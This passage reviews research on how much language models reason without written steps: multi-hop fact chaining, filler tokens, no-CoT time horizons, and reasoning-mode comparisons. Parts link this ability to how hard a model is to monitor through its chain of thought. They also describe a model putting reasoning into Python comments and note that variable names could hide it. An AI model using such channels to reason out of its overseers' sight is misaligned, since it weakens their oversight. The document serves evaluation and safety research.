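Yang and colleagues had the whole training sequence for the open model OLMo 7B, so they could check whether it learned the single facts before it answered the chained questions. Of the 110 chained questions for which it learned both single facts and was unlikely to be guessing, it answered 13 correctly at some point in training. In 12 of those 13, it had learned the single facts first. This is good evidence that OLMo really chained facts, though it rarely did so.

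### Invented facts

Experimenters can rule out shared documents by inventing the facts. Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on facts about fictional couples. In one example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. For 450 of the 693 couples, the training data also included the two-hop question about the spouse's birthplace, with its answer, so that the models could learn to combine the two facts. The other 243 were for testing. All four models recalled the single facts and could usually combine them in writing, but their direct answers were no better than chance.

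Balesni and colleagues then tried to remove the layer-order problem. They trained Llama's layers 0 to 12 on the marriages and layers 12 to 24 on the birthplaces, but direct answers still failed. Training the model to represent the spouse's name partway through the network didn't help either. Llama had some success when both facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt.

Llama also had some success when one of the facts was real. For example, Balesni and colleagues taught it that the fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked when her favourite language was released. Across 17 sets of such facts, Llama recalled the invented fact more than 99% of the time and the real one about 65% of the time. It correctly answered about 20% of the two-hop questions, or roughly three in ten of those for which it could recall both facts. No training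 document could have linked Nadia to the release date, so the model must have combined the facts itself.

The first version of the paper was titled *The Two-Hop Curse* (2024). The later version reaches a more mixed conclusion and warns that artificial set-ups can hide an ability models have, just as shortcuts can make them appear to have one they lack. Both versions describe models from 2024.

Balesni and colleagues could not explain why a single real fact made such a difference. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) offer a possible reason in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*. They controlled which fictional people appeared in pretraining texts that combine facts. Models learned to answer new two-hop questions about the people in those texts but never about the others, even with 97% accuracy on single facts. Scala probably appears in many such texts, while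 Hay appears in none. Nadia doesn't appear in any either, so exposure may matter more for the bridge than for the starting item.

A model can also fail after finding the bridge. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites studies of model internals in which the correct bridge was present but later layers often did not use it.

### Greenblatt's results from January 2026

Greenblatt returned to real facts but chained ones that have little to do with each other. Each chain passes through a whole number, such as an age at death or an atomic number. The number identifies an element, a US state by its order of joining the union, or an award winner by year. A further hop might lead from the state to its flower. For example, Gemini 3 Pro correctly named the flower of the state whose place in that order equals Alexander Pushkin's age at death. Pushkin died at 37, the 37th state is Nebraska,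 and its flower is the goldenrod.

He designed the questions so that always giving the most common answer would score below 5%. He also avoided phrases like "the 17th US president", which is used so often for Andrew Johnson that it barely requires a lookup. He relied on the facts being unrelated instead of searching training documents for shared mentions, as Yang and colleagues did. Many of the questions also require adding 1900 to a number, which the hop count doesn't include.

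| Model | Two hops, no filler | Two hops, with filler | Three hops, no filler | Three hops, with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

The filler was a count from 1 to 300 after the question. Repeating the question worked about as well. GPT-4, a much older model, got 9.7% of two-hop and 3.9% of three-hop questions right with its best prompt. Every model was at or near chance on four-hop questions.

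Gemini's scores without filler match a simple prediction, but probably by coincidence. The prediction assumes that each fact in a chain sits at a random depth in the network and that the model can answer only if the facts are in the right order. The probability of that for k facts is 1/k!, which is 50% for two hops, 17% for three and 4% for four. Filler tokens can't carry a result back to an earlier layer, so they shouldn't help if order is the limit, but they raised Gemini's three-hop score to twice the predicted value. Opus 4 scored far below the prediction, and putting the facts in the right order did not help Balesni and colleagues' model.

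Opus 4 also did better than its successor, Opus 4.5, so a newer model isn't necessarily better at chaining facts internally. Greenblatt gives no reason for the difference. Opus 4.5 is cheaper to use, which might mean that it is a smaller model with less room to store facts redundantly, but Anthropic does not publish model sizes.

The choice of facts matters even more. On a two-hop set limited to better-known facts about elements and states, Opus 4's score rose from 31% to 52% while Gemini's fell from 60% to 53%, cutting Gemini's lead from 29 points to one. Greenblatt's tentative explanation is that Gemini is unusually good at recalling award winners.

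### Is recall or chaining the hard part?

A model might fail to chain facts because it can't recall one of them. *GPT-5, Gemini-3 recall lost facts via reasoning* (Dickson, 2026) describes a study by Google Research and the Technion in which GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the tested facts but failed to recall about a third without extra reasoning. At that rate, a model would recall both facts of a two-hop question about 44% of the time.

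Greenblatt's facts seem to be easier. Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single-hop questions correctly. He also asked models to add two recalled numbers, which they can recall in parallel, and then name the element whose atomic number is the sum.

| Task, without written steps | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Add two recalled numbers | 89.0% | 85.7% |
| Add two recalled numbers, then name the element | 36.0% | 7.3% |

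These scores are for Gemini with filler and Opus with five repeats of the question. If Gemini's errors were independent and it made none in the addition, it must have recalled each number about 94% of the time to get 89% of the sums right. Naming an element from its atomic number is also easy by itself. The big drop therefore comes from having to look up a fact using a number the model has only just computed.

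Models also did better at adding the answers to N questions than at following a chain of N hops, though the gap was smaller than Greenblatt had expected. When Gemini added six recalled numbers, 75% of its answers were within 10 of the correct total, which was typically close to 300. In a chain, a small error at one hop makes the final answer wrong. For example, a model that recalls Tesla's age at death as 85 instead of 86 will answer astatine instead of radon.

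In another control, Greenblatt gave Opus 4.5 the facts in the prompt, with a table for each hop listing every possible entry, such as the physics Nobel winner for each year. When he repeated the question and the tables, the model got every two-hop and three-hop question right and more than 75% of the four-hop ones. So Opus 4.5 can carry out a four-step chain in one forward pass when each step only requires finding a matching entry. It may still have too few layers for four hops from memory, because recalling a fact could take more layers than finding it in a table.

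### Leo Gao's prediction

In January 2023, the AI researcher Leo Gao predicted that language models would continue to struggle to combine facts without written reasoning. He set up questions on Manifold, a prediction market, about whether a model could solve two such problems by 2026. The first is to add uranium's atomic number to Euler's age at death (92 + 76 = 168). The second is to name the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube (76 + 6 = 82, which is lead).

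Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro solved the sum in all 128 attempts. Gemini named the element 80% of the time with filler and 20% without, while Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 failed all 128 attempts. Greenblatt concluded that Gao's prediction was wrong and that both markets should resolve to yes.

That seems right, with some reservations about the element question. Only Gemini solved it, and Greenblatt usually needed solved examples to stop Gemini from reasoning. The market probably did not intend to allow them. The problem had also been public for almost three years. Gemini's 36% on new questions of the same kind is a better guide to its ability and still contradicts the prediction. One of Gao's markets was still unresolved in September 2026, when traders put the chance of a yes at 68%.

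### Later results from 2026

*GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, a post from September 2026, compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 handwritten prompts. Astra did at least as well as Sol on every prompt. Each model gave 540 replies, and the API reported no reasoning tokens for any of them.

Four of the prompts use the same chain, and each longer version adds a link to the front. The shortest asks for the inventor after whom Belgrade's international airport is named, and for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in the inventor's surname. The inventor is Tesla, the number is five and the element is boron. The second prompt replaces Belgrade's name with a description, the last national capital downstream on the Danube. The third also describes the Danube as the longest river through Ulm, and the fourth describes Ulm as Einstein's birthplace.

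| Where the chain starts | Steps | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 3 | 100% | 30% |
| The Danube | 4 | 70% | 0% |
| Ulm | 5 | 62% | 4% |
| Einstein | 6 | 20% | 0% |

The post puts Astra's limit at roughly four to five hops when some of the facts are fairly obscure, and Sol's at two to three. Astra is clearly ahead, but the exact limit is uncertain. The percentages come from asking each question 20 or 50 times, so they measure how consistently a model answers that question, not how many questions of that length it can answer. Most surnames have between four and nine letters, so a model could guess boron fairly often, and Astra's 20% on the longest chain is weak evidence that it can take six steps. Tesla is also an easy guess for an inventor with an airport. Yang and colleagues' check would help, which is to ask the question without naming the city and see whether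 the model still answers boron.

The post suggests that looping helps because the model gets several chances to retrieve facts from its early layers. In principle, this would solve the layer-order problem, since k passes are enough for k hops in any order if each pass recovers at least the next fact. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* guesses that Astra makes three or four passes, which would fit its results, but OpenAI has not confirmed the number. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026) reports that some architectural changes improve reasoning without written steps, and so does making the base model better at predicting text. Astra may have benefited from both.

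Small models still do poorly at chaining facts without writing them down. In tests from November 2026, *Physics of Language Models* (2026) gave models the birth years of three people, matched three other people to them by birth year, and then asked about one of those other people. Random guessing scores 33.3%. Even after training on a trillion tokens, only transformers with 8 billion weights reached about 50%, and most of that advantage disappeared when the prompt included 500 tokens of unrelated text. The same models were nearly perfect when the question needed only one of the stated years.

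### Hops and planning depth

Chained facts and star graphs both require a model to use one result to get the next, but they measure different abilities. On star graphs of depth 3, which take two lookups, GPT-4o's skill without examples was 0.68. On two-hop questions, it got 84.5% right when the bridge was a country and 5.7% when it was a year. Both tasks take two lookups, but its score on the questions ranged from far below its graph score to above it, depending on the type of fact.

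Astra shows a similar gap between working from the prompt and working from memory. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that Astra scored 100% on N-hop lookup with up to ten hops, while GPT-5.5 scored 63% overall. The post lists the task under abstract reasoning, so the links are probably in the prompt. When Astra had to recall the facts from memory, it became unreliable at around four or five hops.

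A model with a planning depth of 7 may therefore be unable to chain six or seven facts, and a model that fails at four hops may still succeed on a graph of depth 5. To compare the two abilities, a tester could give one model the same chains of facts with and without tables in the prompt, along with star graphs that need the same number of lookups. Greenblatt has published the code that generates his questions, so the tester would not have to write new ones.

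## Mathematics answered at once: time horizons and filler tokens

A competition mathematics problem has no set number of steps, unlike star graphs and chained facts, because one student may need a page of algebra where another spots a symmetry. Testers therefore measure difficulty by the time a person would need. A model's no-CoT time horizon is the time people take to solve problems that the model gets right half the time when it must answer at once. In December 2025, Greenblatt put this at 3.5 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and found that the horizon had been doubling about every nine months.

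### Finding problems the models had not memorised

Greenblatt first tried the public MATH dataset and past papers from two American school competitions, the AMC and the harder AIME. Opus 4.5 answered 80% to 90% of these problems at once, and it did no worse on the hard ones. A model that works out its answers should fail more often as problems get harder, but difficulty shouldn't affect its recall of memorised answers. Greenblatt concluded that the model had seen many of the answers in training and rejected all three sources.

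His replacement has 907 mostly easy problems. About 600 come from MATHCOUNTS, an American competition for middle schools, about 250 from Hungarian high school competitions, and about 40 from an HMMT tournament held after the models' training cutoff. In most of the sources, the answer is not next to the problem. For both Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, success rates fell smoothly as difficulty rose in each of the three groups.

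This check shows that the scores do not come mainly from memorised answers, but some answers could still be memorised. Greenblatt thinks most of the problems were probably in the training data, and a few may have appeared there with their answers.

The answer key also has errors. Claude extracted the problems from PDF files with little checking, and Greenblatt thinks fewer than 98% of the answers are correct. With 12,000 tokens of reasoning, Opus 4.5 got 90.6% of all the problems right and 97.6% of the easier ones, so the errors cannot be very common. Greenblatt shares the dataset only on request, which helps keep it out of future training data but makes the results harder for others to check.

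Each prompt contained ten example problems with only their final answers, followed by the test problem. A guessed number is almost never correct on these problems, so accuracy needs no correction for chance, unlike accuracy on star graphs.

### From solving times to a time horizon

Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to estimate how long each problem would take the median student who qualifies for the AIME. Each model then answered all the problems at once, and he fitted a curve of success against estimated time. The method comes from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. Its curve is

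p(t) = σ( β × (log h − log t) ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

which is the same as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p(t) is the chance of success on a problem that takes a person time t. The fitted values of h and β are those that make the observed right and wrong answers most likely. The time horizon is h, the value of t at which the chance of success is one half. The slope β sets how quickly that chance falls as problems get longer.

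The table shows two curves with a horizon of 3.5 minutes. The slopes are only illustrations.

| Human solving time | Success if β = 1 | Success if β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 88% | 98% |
| 1 minute | 78% | 92% |
| 3.5 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 7 minutes | 33% | 20% |
| 14 minutes | 20% | 6% |

A model with a horizon of 3.5 minutes is therefore unreliable on problems of that length. It succeeds 80% of the time on problems of length h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is 52 seconds on the shallower curve and 1 minute 45 seconds on the steeper one.

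The raw results support the 3.5-minute time horizon without a fitted curve. When the prompt stated each problem five times, Opus 4.5 correctly answered about half of the problems estimated to take three to four minutes. The 50% point is more like the half-skill ceiling on star graphs than the ceiling based on beating chance, because it marks where a model succeeds fairly often rather than where it first succeeds.

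### How far the figures could move

No students sat these problems against a clock. If Opus 4.5 overestimated every solving time by a factor of two, the true horizon would be 1.75 minutes, but the doubling time would still be nine months. An error that changes with difficulty would be more serious. Suppose that

real time = C × (estimated time)^a

for some constants C and a. Every horizon then changes in the same way, and the number of doublings between an old model and a new one is multiplied by a. With a = 1.5, the doubling time would be six months, and with a = 0.75 it would be a year.

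The estimates could also be circular if Opus 4.5 gives long times to problems that are hard for it. Success would then follow the estimates more closely than real students' times, and the curve would look steeper than it should.

The estimates are weakest for very short problems. Greenblatt doubts that estimates below 30 seconds mean much, and he left GPT-3.5 and two small Claude models out of the time horizon results partly because he had too few problems that short. This makes the early part of the trend less reliable, because the older models have shorter horizons.

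METR examined such errors in its own results in March 2026. Its tasks are mostly in software and research, and people were timed on many of them. Even so, METR estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of untimed estimates within a factor of four. Correcting for this noise might lower the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, the best model METR had tested, by about 30%, though METR could not rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%.

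The estimated horizon also depends on the shape of the fitted curve. A logistic curve with a normal slope predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures on those tasks make the fitted slope shallower. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its performance had only improved. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

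Wrong answers in Greenblatt's answer key would have the same flattening effect, because they would make a model seem to fail easy problems. His 50% horizon for Opus 4.5 is probably less sensitive to this than METR's for Opus 4.6, because METR's was close to the length of its longest tasks, whereas Greenblatt had many problems shorter and longer than 3.5 minutes.

METR thinks the choice of tasks creates more uncertainty than the analysis does. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that when METR expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228, GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55%, one GPT-4 version's fell by 57%, and the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. New testing software caused a small part of the change, but most came from the tasks and from random variation between runs.

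Greenblatt's problems are a narrow sample. About two thirds come from one competition for middle schools, and many depend heavily on arithmetic. Memorisation could also inflate the horizon. If a model had memorised 10% of the answers at every level of difficulty, it would reach 50% overall by working out only 44% of the rest. On a curve with β = 1, its estimated horizon would be 25% too long.

The safest figure to quote for Opus 4.5's horizon is therefore a few minutes. The doubling time is less certain because it depends on how long very easy problems take to solve compared with harder ones.

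### GPT-6 Astra and the trend

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has since made a similar measurement on newer models, which it published in December 2026 in a technical report by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*. Without written steps, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技 in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). The best figure for any earlier model that AISI tested was about 6 minutes.

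Greenblatt's trend predicts a figure close to the 6 minutes. The trend was at 3.5 minutes in November 2025, when Anthropic released Opus 4.5, and doubling every nine months brings it to about 7 minutes by Astra's release in September 2026. Astra's 40 minutes is 2.7 doublings above 6 minutes, or about two years of progress at the old rate.

The size of this jump is uncertain because AISI and Greenblatt used different reference students, and both of AISI's times are estimates. Long estimates are also more likely to be too high, because the longest in any noisy set tend to include the largest overestimates. But even if the true time were 20 minutes rather than 40, Astra would be more than a year ahead of the trend.

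Better training alone would more naturally produce a steady rise than a jump, so the looping that outside researchers suspect in Astra is a plausible cause of the jump. Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI treat no-CoT ability as one of two rough indicators of how hard a model is to monitor through its chain of thought. Developers' safety documents now cover monitorability too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, has a chapter on it that includes an external evaluation by AISI.

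### Filler tokens and repeated problems

Opus 4.5 got 45% of the 907 problems right when the prompt stated each one once and asked for the answer. Its score rose to 51% when Greenblatt either added a count from 1 to 300 after the problem or stated the problem five times. Both changes give the model more token positions to compute in before it answers, without letting it write anything.

The gain is about 50 problems. Each problem appeared in both conditions, so Greenblatt could compare the results problem by problem. In that test, a difference this large would arise by chance less than once in a million tries, compared with about once in a hundred if the two conditions had used separate samples of problems.

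The content of the filler hardly mattered for Opus 4.5, which scored 50% with a row of ellipses and 51% with 300 words of lorem ipsum.

The prompt described the filler as extra space for the model to process the problem. A reader of Greenblatt's results suggested that this sentence might explain the higher score, because it hinted that the tester expected a correct answer. The reader proposed calling the numbers distractors that gave the model space "to forget the problem". Greenblatt tried changing the wording on Opus 4.5 and found that it made almost no difference to the score, which depended on whether the filler was there.

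Scores rose steadily with more filler or more repeats up to a point, but very large amounts often lowered them. Repeats were generally more reliable than filler, especially in weaker models. Greenblatt thinks models start to benefit from repeats once they reach a certain level of ability, and that the gain then stays at around 0.4 doublings of the time horizon. Since 2^0.4 is about 1.3, Opus 4.5's time horizon of 3.5 minutes would be about 2.7 minutes without repeats. At nine months per doubling, the gain from repeating the problem equals between three and four months of progress.

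These results reversed what researchers had believed about filler. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues replaced written reasoning with rows of dots and found no benefit. In 2024, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman showed that small transformers could learn to use dots, but only after special training on a task that splits into parallel parts. Goyal and colleagues trained models with a dedicated "pause" token, which helped consistently only when they used it from the start of training. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) describes this and other kinds of token without readable content as expanding the computation in a forward pass. The earliest model in which Greenblatt could measure a gain without special training on filler was Claude Opus 3, from March 2024, so the early null results were probably right about the models of their time.

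### What extra positions can add

Extra positions add almost no depth to the computation, but they can still help with a problem that looks sequential. To add 4,786 and 3,547, a person works from right to left and waits for each carry. A model with extra positions could split the sum into 86 + 47 on the right and 47 + 35 on the left. While one position computes the right half, 133, another can compute both possible results for the left half, 82 without a carry and 83 with one. A later layer then selects 83 and joins it to 33, which gives 8,333. This method takes more computation but removes a sequential step.

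The trick fails when there are too many possibilities to prepare for. If each step needs the exact result of the previous one, and that result could be any of thousands of numbers, adding more filler doesn't let the model carry out more steps in sequence than its layers allow. Mathematics problems contain both kinds of step, so filler should help with some of them and have no effect on others.

In *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks looked inside two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, to see what they compute at filler positions. One task was to solve a short system of equations. For example, if ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, what is 3da − 79? The intermediate values are 102, 81 and 243, and the answer is 164. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on this task from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%.

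Brauer and colleagues read the intermediate values with the logit lens, which converts a vector from inside the model into the token it is closest to producing. Without filler, the values appeared at the final position, with early values in lower layers and the answer in higher ones. With 25 dots, they appeared in the same layer order but were spread across the dots. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. This fits the idea that dots add room and written steps add depth, though Brauer and colleagues warn that it is a visual comparison on a single task.

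It is unclear why filler tokens double the score on a chain of dependent steps. The model must already have had enough layers, since it solved almost a third of the systems without any filler. Perhaps several positions carry out the same chain, so the final position can use a correct copy when others contain an error.

Brauer and colleagues found that when the model failed to add two recalled facts, both numbers were present at the filler positions but the sum never appeared. To test whether the model uses what it computes at these positions, they took sums of one recalled fact and a given number, and copied the stored vectors at the filler positions from one question into another. The model then gave the first question's answer 13% of the time, and that answer became much more likely in general. Filler placed before the question did not help on any of the tasks. This is also consistent with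 the model computing at the filler positions, because positions before the question have no access to it.

### Models that do not benefit, and a warning about mechanism

In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda tested filler on 13 models with ten solved examples in the prompt. One task was nested arithmetic with five to seven operations, modelled on an earlier test by Greenblatt, and the other was multiplying two four-digit numbers. The table shows some of the results when the filler was a count from 1 to 100.

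| Model | Arithmetic, no filler | Arithmetic, filler | Multiplication, no filler | Multiplication, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | 57.0% | 71.8% | 81.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.7% | 91.7% | 65.7% | 72.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% | 61.7% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% | 32.7% | 70.6% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% | 9.7% | 69.6% | 69.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.2% | 26.2% | 33.2% | 30.9% |
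| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 98.5% | 100.0% |

The 30-point gain for Opus 4.6 is much less reliable than it looks. Opus 4.6 does not accept prefills, and Baherwani and colleagues warn that its results may reflect which replies they could use. Judging by the margins of error, the results for most models cover all 1,000 problems, but the arithmetic results for Opus 4.6 cover only about 410 replies without filler and 80 with it. The paper's abstract evidently leaves this gain out, since it gives 13 points as the largest.

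GPT-5.5's near-perfect scores also call for caution. GPT-5.2 solved only 23.2% of the same arithmetic problems, and neither model accepts a prefill. GPT-5.5 may be that much better, but checking its output token counts would help rule out hidden or written steps. If the scores are valid, these tasks are too easy to show whether filler helps the strongest models.

The best filler also depends on the rest of the prompt. Baherwani and colleagues tried 17 kinds of filler on Qwen3-235B, including digits of pi, Fibonacci numbers and names of animals. On multiplication, the kinds that did the most harm without solved examples gave the best results with five or ten examples. A tester who tries only one filler with one prompt could therefore wrongly conclude that a model cannot use filler.

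Some of the benefit may not come from extra computation on the problem. Baherwani and colleagues prevented Qwen3-235B's filler positions from drawing on anything earlier in the prompt, including the question, and filler still improved the model's scores on multiplication without solved examples. Those positions could not have worked on the question, so the filler must have helped in another way, perhaps by changing how the final position divided its attention. Brauer and colleagues' transplants show that DeepSeek V3 does compute useful values at filler positions, but a higher score with filler does not by itself show that other models do the same.

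Filler can also disrupt the answer format. Some word lists caused another model, Qwen3.5-397B, to start writing long replies. Its accuracy on multiplication fell to near zero as a result, so the drop doesn't measure how well the model multiplies.

A model can sometimes write the filler itself. Brauer and colleagues gave Kimi K2.5 solved examples with filler and told it not to reason in words. It wrote its own filler in 71% of attempts. In those attempts, its accuracy on the systems of equations rose from 28.7% to 39.2% with dots and to 45.8% with counting. Selection could affect these gains too, since they leave out attempts where the model did not comply.

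### Repeats in place of solved examples

Greenblatt also tested repeating the question on his sums of two recalled facts. With no solved examples, Opus 4.5 got 64.7% right when the question appeared once and 84.7% when it appeared five times. Adding ten examples to the five repeats raised this only to 85.7%. Claude Sonnet 4 did slightly better with repeats alone than with repeats and examples together.

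Greenblatt could not explain why repeats can replace examples. Repeats and examples probably don't both work by giving the model extra room to compute, because examples come before the question, and Brauer and colleagues found no benefit from filler placed there. Repeats might make it clearer that the prompt asks for a single number, as examples do. Or examples might help the model compute the sum more efficiently, while repeats give it enough room that efficiency matters less.

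Whatever the reason, a zero-shot score can seriously understate what a model can do without written reasoning. Opus 4.5's zero-shot score of 64.7% means it fails on about a third of these sums, but with a longer prompt the same model fails on fewer than one in six. The zero-shot score is therefore only a lower bound on ability, though it is still the right one for predicting how the model will do when a user simply asks the question.

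GPT-5.4 did much better on deep star graphs after three solved examples, perhaps because they showed it how the task works. Given the result on fact sums, stating the graph several times without examples might help just as much.

Repeating the problem might help more on graphs than on sums. The model would have already seen the target when it read the second copy of the graph, so it could trace only the branch that leads there instead of linking edges on every branch. A tester could separate the effect of repeats from that of solved examples by using four prompts for each graph: with and without the examples, and with the graph stated once or five times. If repeats alone brought GPT-5.4 to depth 7, its zero-shot ceiling of 5 would be due more to how the prompt presents the graph than to a limit on what the model can compute.

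## Comparing a model with reasoning on and off

Most estimates of how much reasoning helps a model come from running it once with its reasoning mode on and once with it off. People use the difference between the two scores to answer three questions that need different tests.

| Question | What to compare | What the model may write |
|---|---|---|
| What does reasoning mode add for a user? | The same product with the mode on and off | Whatever it normally writes, including tool calls |
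| What do written steps add to a fixed model? | The same weights with written steps and with a no-CoT answer | Free reasoning in one condition, only the answer in the other |
| Which of two models does more internally? | Two models that both give no-CoT answers | Only the answer |

A single benchmark table cannot answer all three. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, tested Alibaba's Qwen3-8B in both modes, along with Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model with no reasoning mode. The table gives accuracy, with the average number of output tokens in brackets. (GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.)

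| Model | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 92.8% (4,384) | 63.3% (11,395) | 59.1% (7,451) |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 82.9% (958) | 24.0% (4,062) | 47.9% (1,365) |
| Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct | 59.9% (703) | 6.7% (1,729) | 30.2% (775) |

For a user, the answer is clear. On AIME problems, reasoning mode adds 39 points and costs nearly three times as many tokens.

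With reasoning off, Qwen3-8B still wrote about 4,000 tokens, although an AIME answer has at most three digits, so the table does not show how much written steps add. If it had to answer immediately, it would presumably score between 0% and 24%, so written steps would add between 39 and 63 points. Qwen3-8B also wrote more than twice as much as the older model, so its 17-point lead does not show that it works out more internally.

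To compare what models do internally, a tester has to stop all of them from writing steps. Ward, Gould and Woodruff did this in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* and found that the time horizon had doubled roughly every year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compares reasoning models with non-reasoning models. Since September 2024, the best reasoning models have gained 14 points a year on its capabilities index, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. The two groups are different models with different training, so these figures don't isolate the effect of written steps.

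### Reasoning in the visible reply

Qwen3's off setting places an empty thinking block at the start of the reply, but the model often still works through the problem in the visible text that follows. Wang and colleagues had another model, GPT-OSS-20B, classify replies from three sizes of Qwen3 with reasoning off, and it labeled 92% to 100% of them as containing visible reasoning. In one reply to an AIME geometry problem, Qwen3-8B went through numbered steps, wrote that something was not correct, and ended with the wrong answer, 51. With reasoning on, it gave the correct answer, 113.

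On some tasks, the answer is a list of steps. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. *BeyondBench* (2025) gave a seven-disk version, which takes 127 moves, to a "vanilla" Qwen3-4B as a contrast to a thinking model. The reply opened with a statement that it would solve the puzzle step by step, then listed correct moves up to move 22. Each move the model wrote became input for the next, so it never had to plan the whole sequence internally.

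None of this matters for the user's question, because users also benefit from the visible steps. The other two questions require answers without chain-of-thought (CoT). Searching replies for words such as "wait" is not enough to confirm that they contain no reasoning, and reply length is a better warning sign. In one of Wang and colleagues' runs on AIME problems, Qwen3-8B's replies contained only 24 such words in total, yet the judge found reasoning in 98% of the replies it classified.

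### Reasoning in tool calls

Epoch AI gives models a Python tool when it tests them on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. Claude Opus 4.5 scored almost as well with thinking off as with thinking on. Taken at face value, this would mean that a model with a no-CoT time horizon of a few minutes on school competition problems could do advanced mathematics without writing anything down.

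Greg Burnham of Epoch AI explained the result on Twitter. Opus 4.5 had used the Python tool to reason: "It just writes long comments, prints something simple, and loops!" Python ignores comments when it runs a program, so the model could fill them with ordinary reasoning. The print statement gave the tool something to return, and the model then got another turn and could continue from its earlier comments. Every intermediate result in a comment went back into the model at layer 1, as it would in a thinking block.

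The safest remedy is to remove the tool or, if the problems need calculation, replace it with a calculator that accepts only a short expression. Deleting the comments before the model's next turn would only partly solve the problem, because the model can use comments it has already written while it is still writing the program. It could also put its reasoning in variable names or printed text. Testers could run all four combinations of thinking on or off and tool on or off to see how much of the missing reasoning the tool replaces.

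Tools change what a score measures, even with reasoning on. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* criticizes xAI for reporting results with Python on AIME and HMMT, two competitions that people are meant to take by hand.

In coding work, the thinking setting may barely change how much a model writes. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, describes a chart of Opus 4.5's coding results in which accuracy rises from about 75% to 81% as output grows from roughly 4,000 to 12,000 tokens, all with extended thinking off. Turning thinking on increased output by only 5.4% on average. The rise in accuracy came with a higher "effort" setting, which, according to *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens*, controls the tokens used in replies, tool calls and reasoning together. An on/off comparison on these tasks would therefore reveal little about how much written steps help, because the model writes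 almost as much with thinking off.

### Matching the token budgets

Reasoning mode usually gives a model more tokens and a separate place to use them. In *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, Ma, He and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the effects of these two changes. They began each reply from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a model trained to think before answering, with a thinking block containing only a statement that thinking was finished. They call this condition "NoThinking", but it removes only the exploratory part of the reasoning, because the model still writes out a solution and an answer.

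With no tight limit on length, NoThinking matched ordinary thinking on two sets of theorem-proving problems while using less than a third of the tokens. On the other five benchmarks, in mathematics and coding, it did worse when each model had a single attempt. Ma and colleagues then gave both conditions the same token budget. When a reply reached the limit, they closed any open thinking block and inserted "Final Answer:" to force an answer. With 700 tokens, NoThinking scored 51.3% on AMC competition problems and thinking scored 28.9%. With around 3,500 tokens, thinking again scored higher on the first attempt.

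The result at 700 tokens mostly shows the effect of cutting off a model that normally writes thousands of tokens. With thinking on, the model had to answer while it was still exploring, whereas with NoThinking it had spent its tokens on a solution. On the coding benchmark, skipping the thinking block hardly shortened the replies, and the model did better with thinking on, even with a small token budget.

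Many of the paper's claims also rest on pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If c of n sampled answers to a question are right, then

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

If a model gets 2 of 10 attempts right, its pass@1 is 20%, but its pass@5, the chance that five of those attempts include a right one, is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. The higher figure helps a user only if something, such as a proof checker, can pick out the right answer. On AIME 2025, with 3,500 tokens per attempt, NoThinking scored 53.7% and thinking scored 40.0% when any right answer counted. When Ma and colleagues chose one answer by a confidence-weighted vote, the scores were 33.3% and 30.0%, a difference of one problem out of 30.

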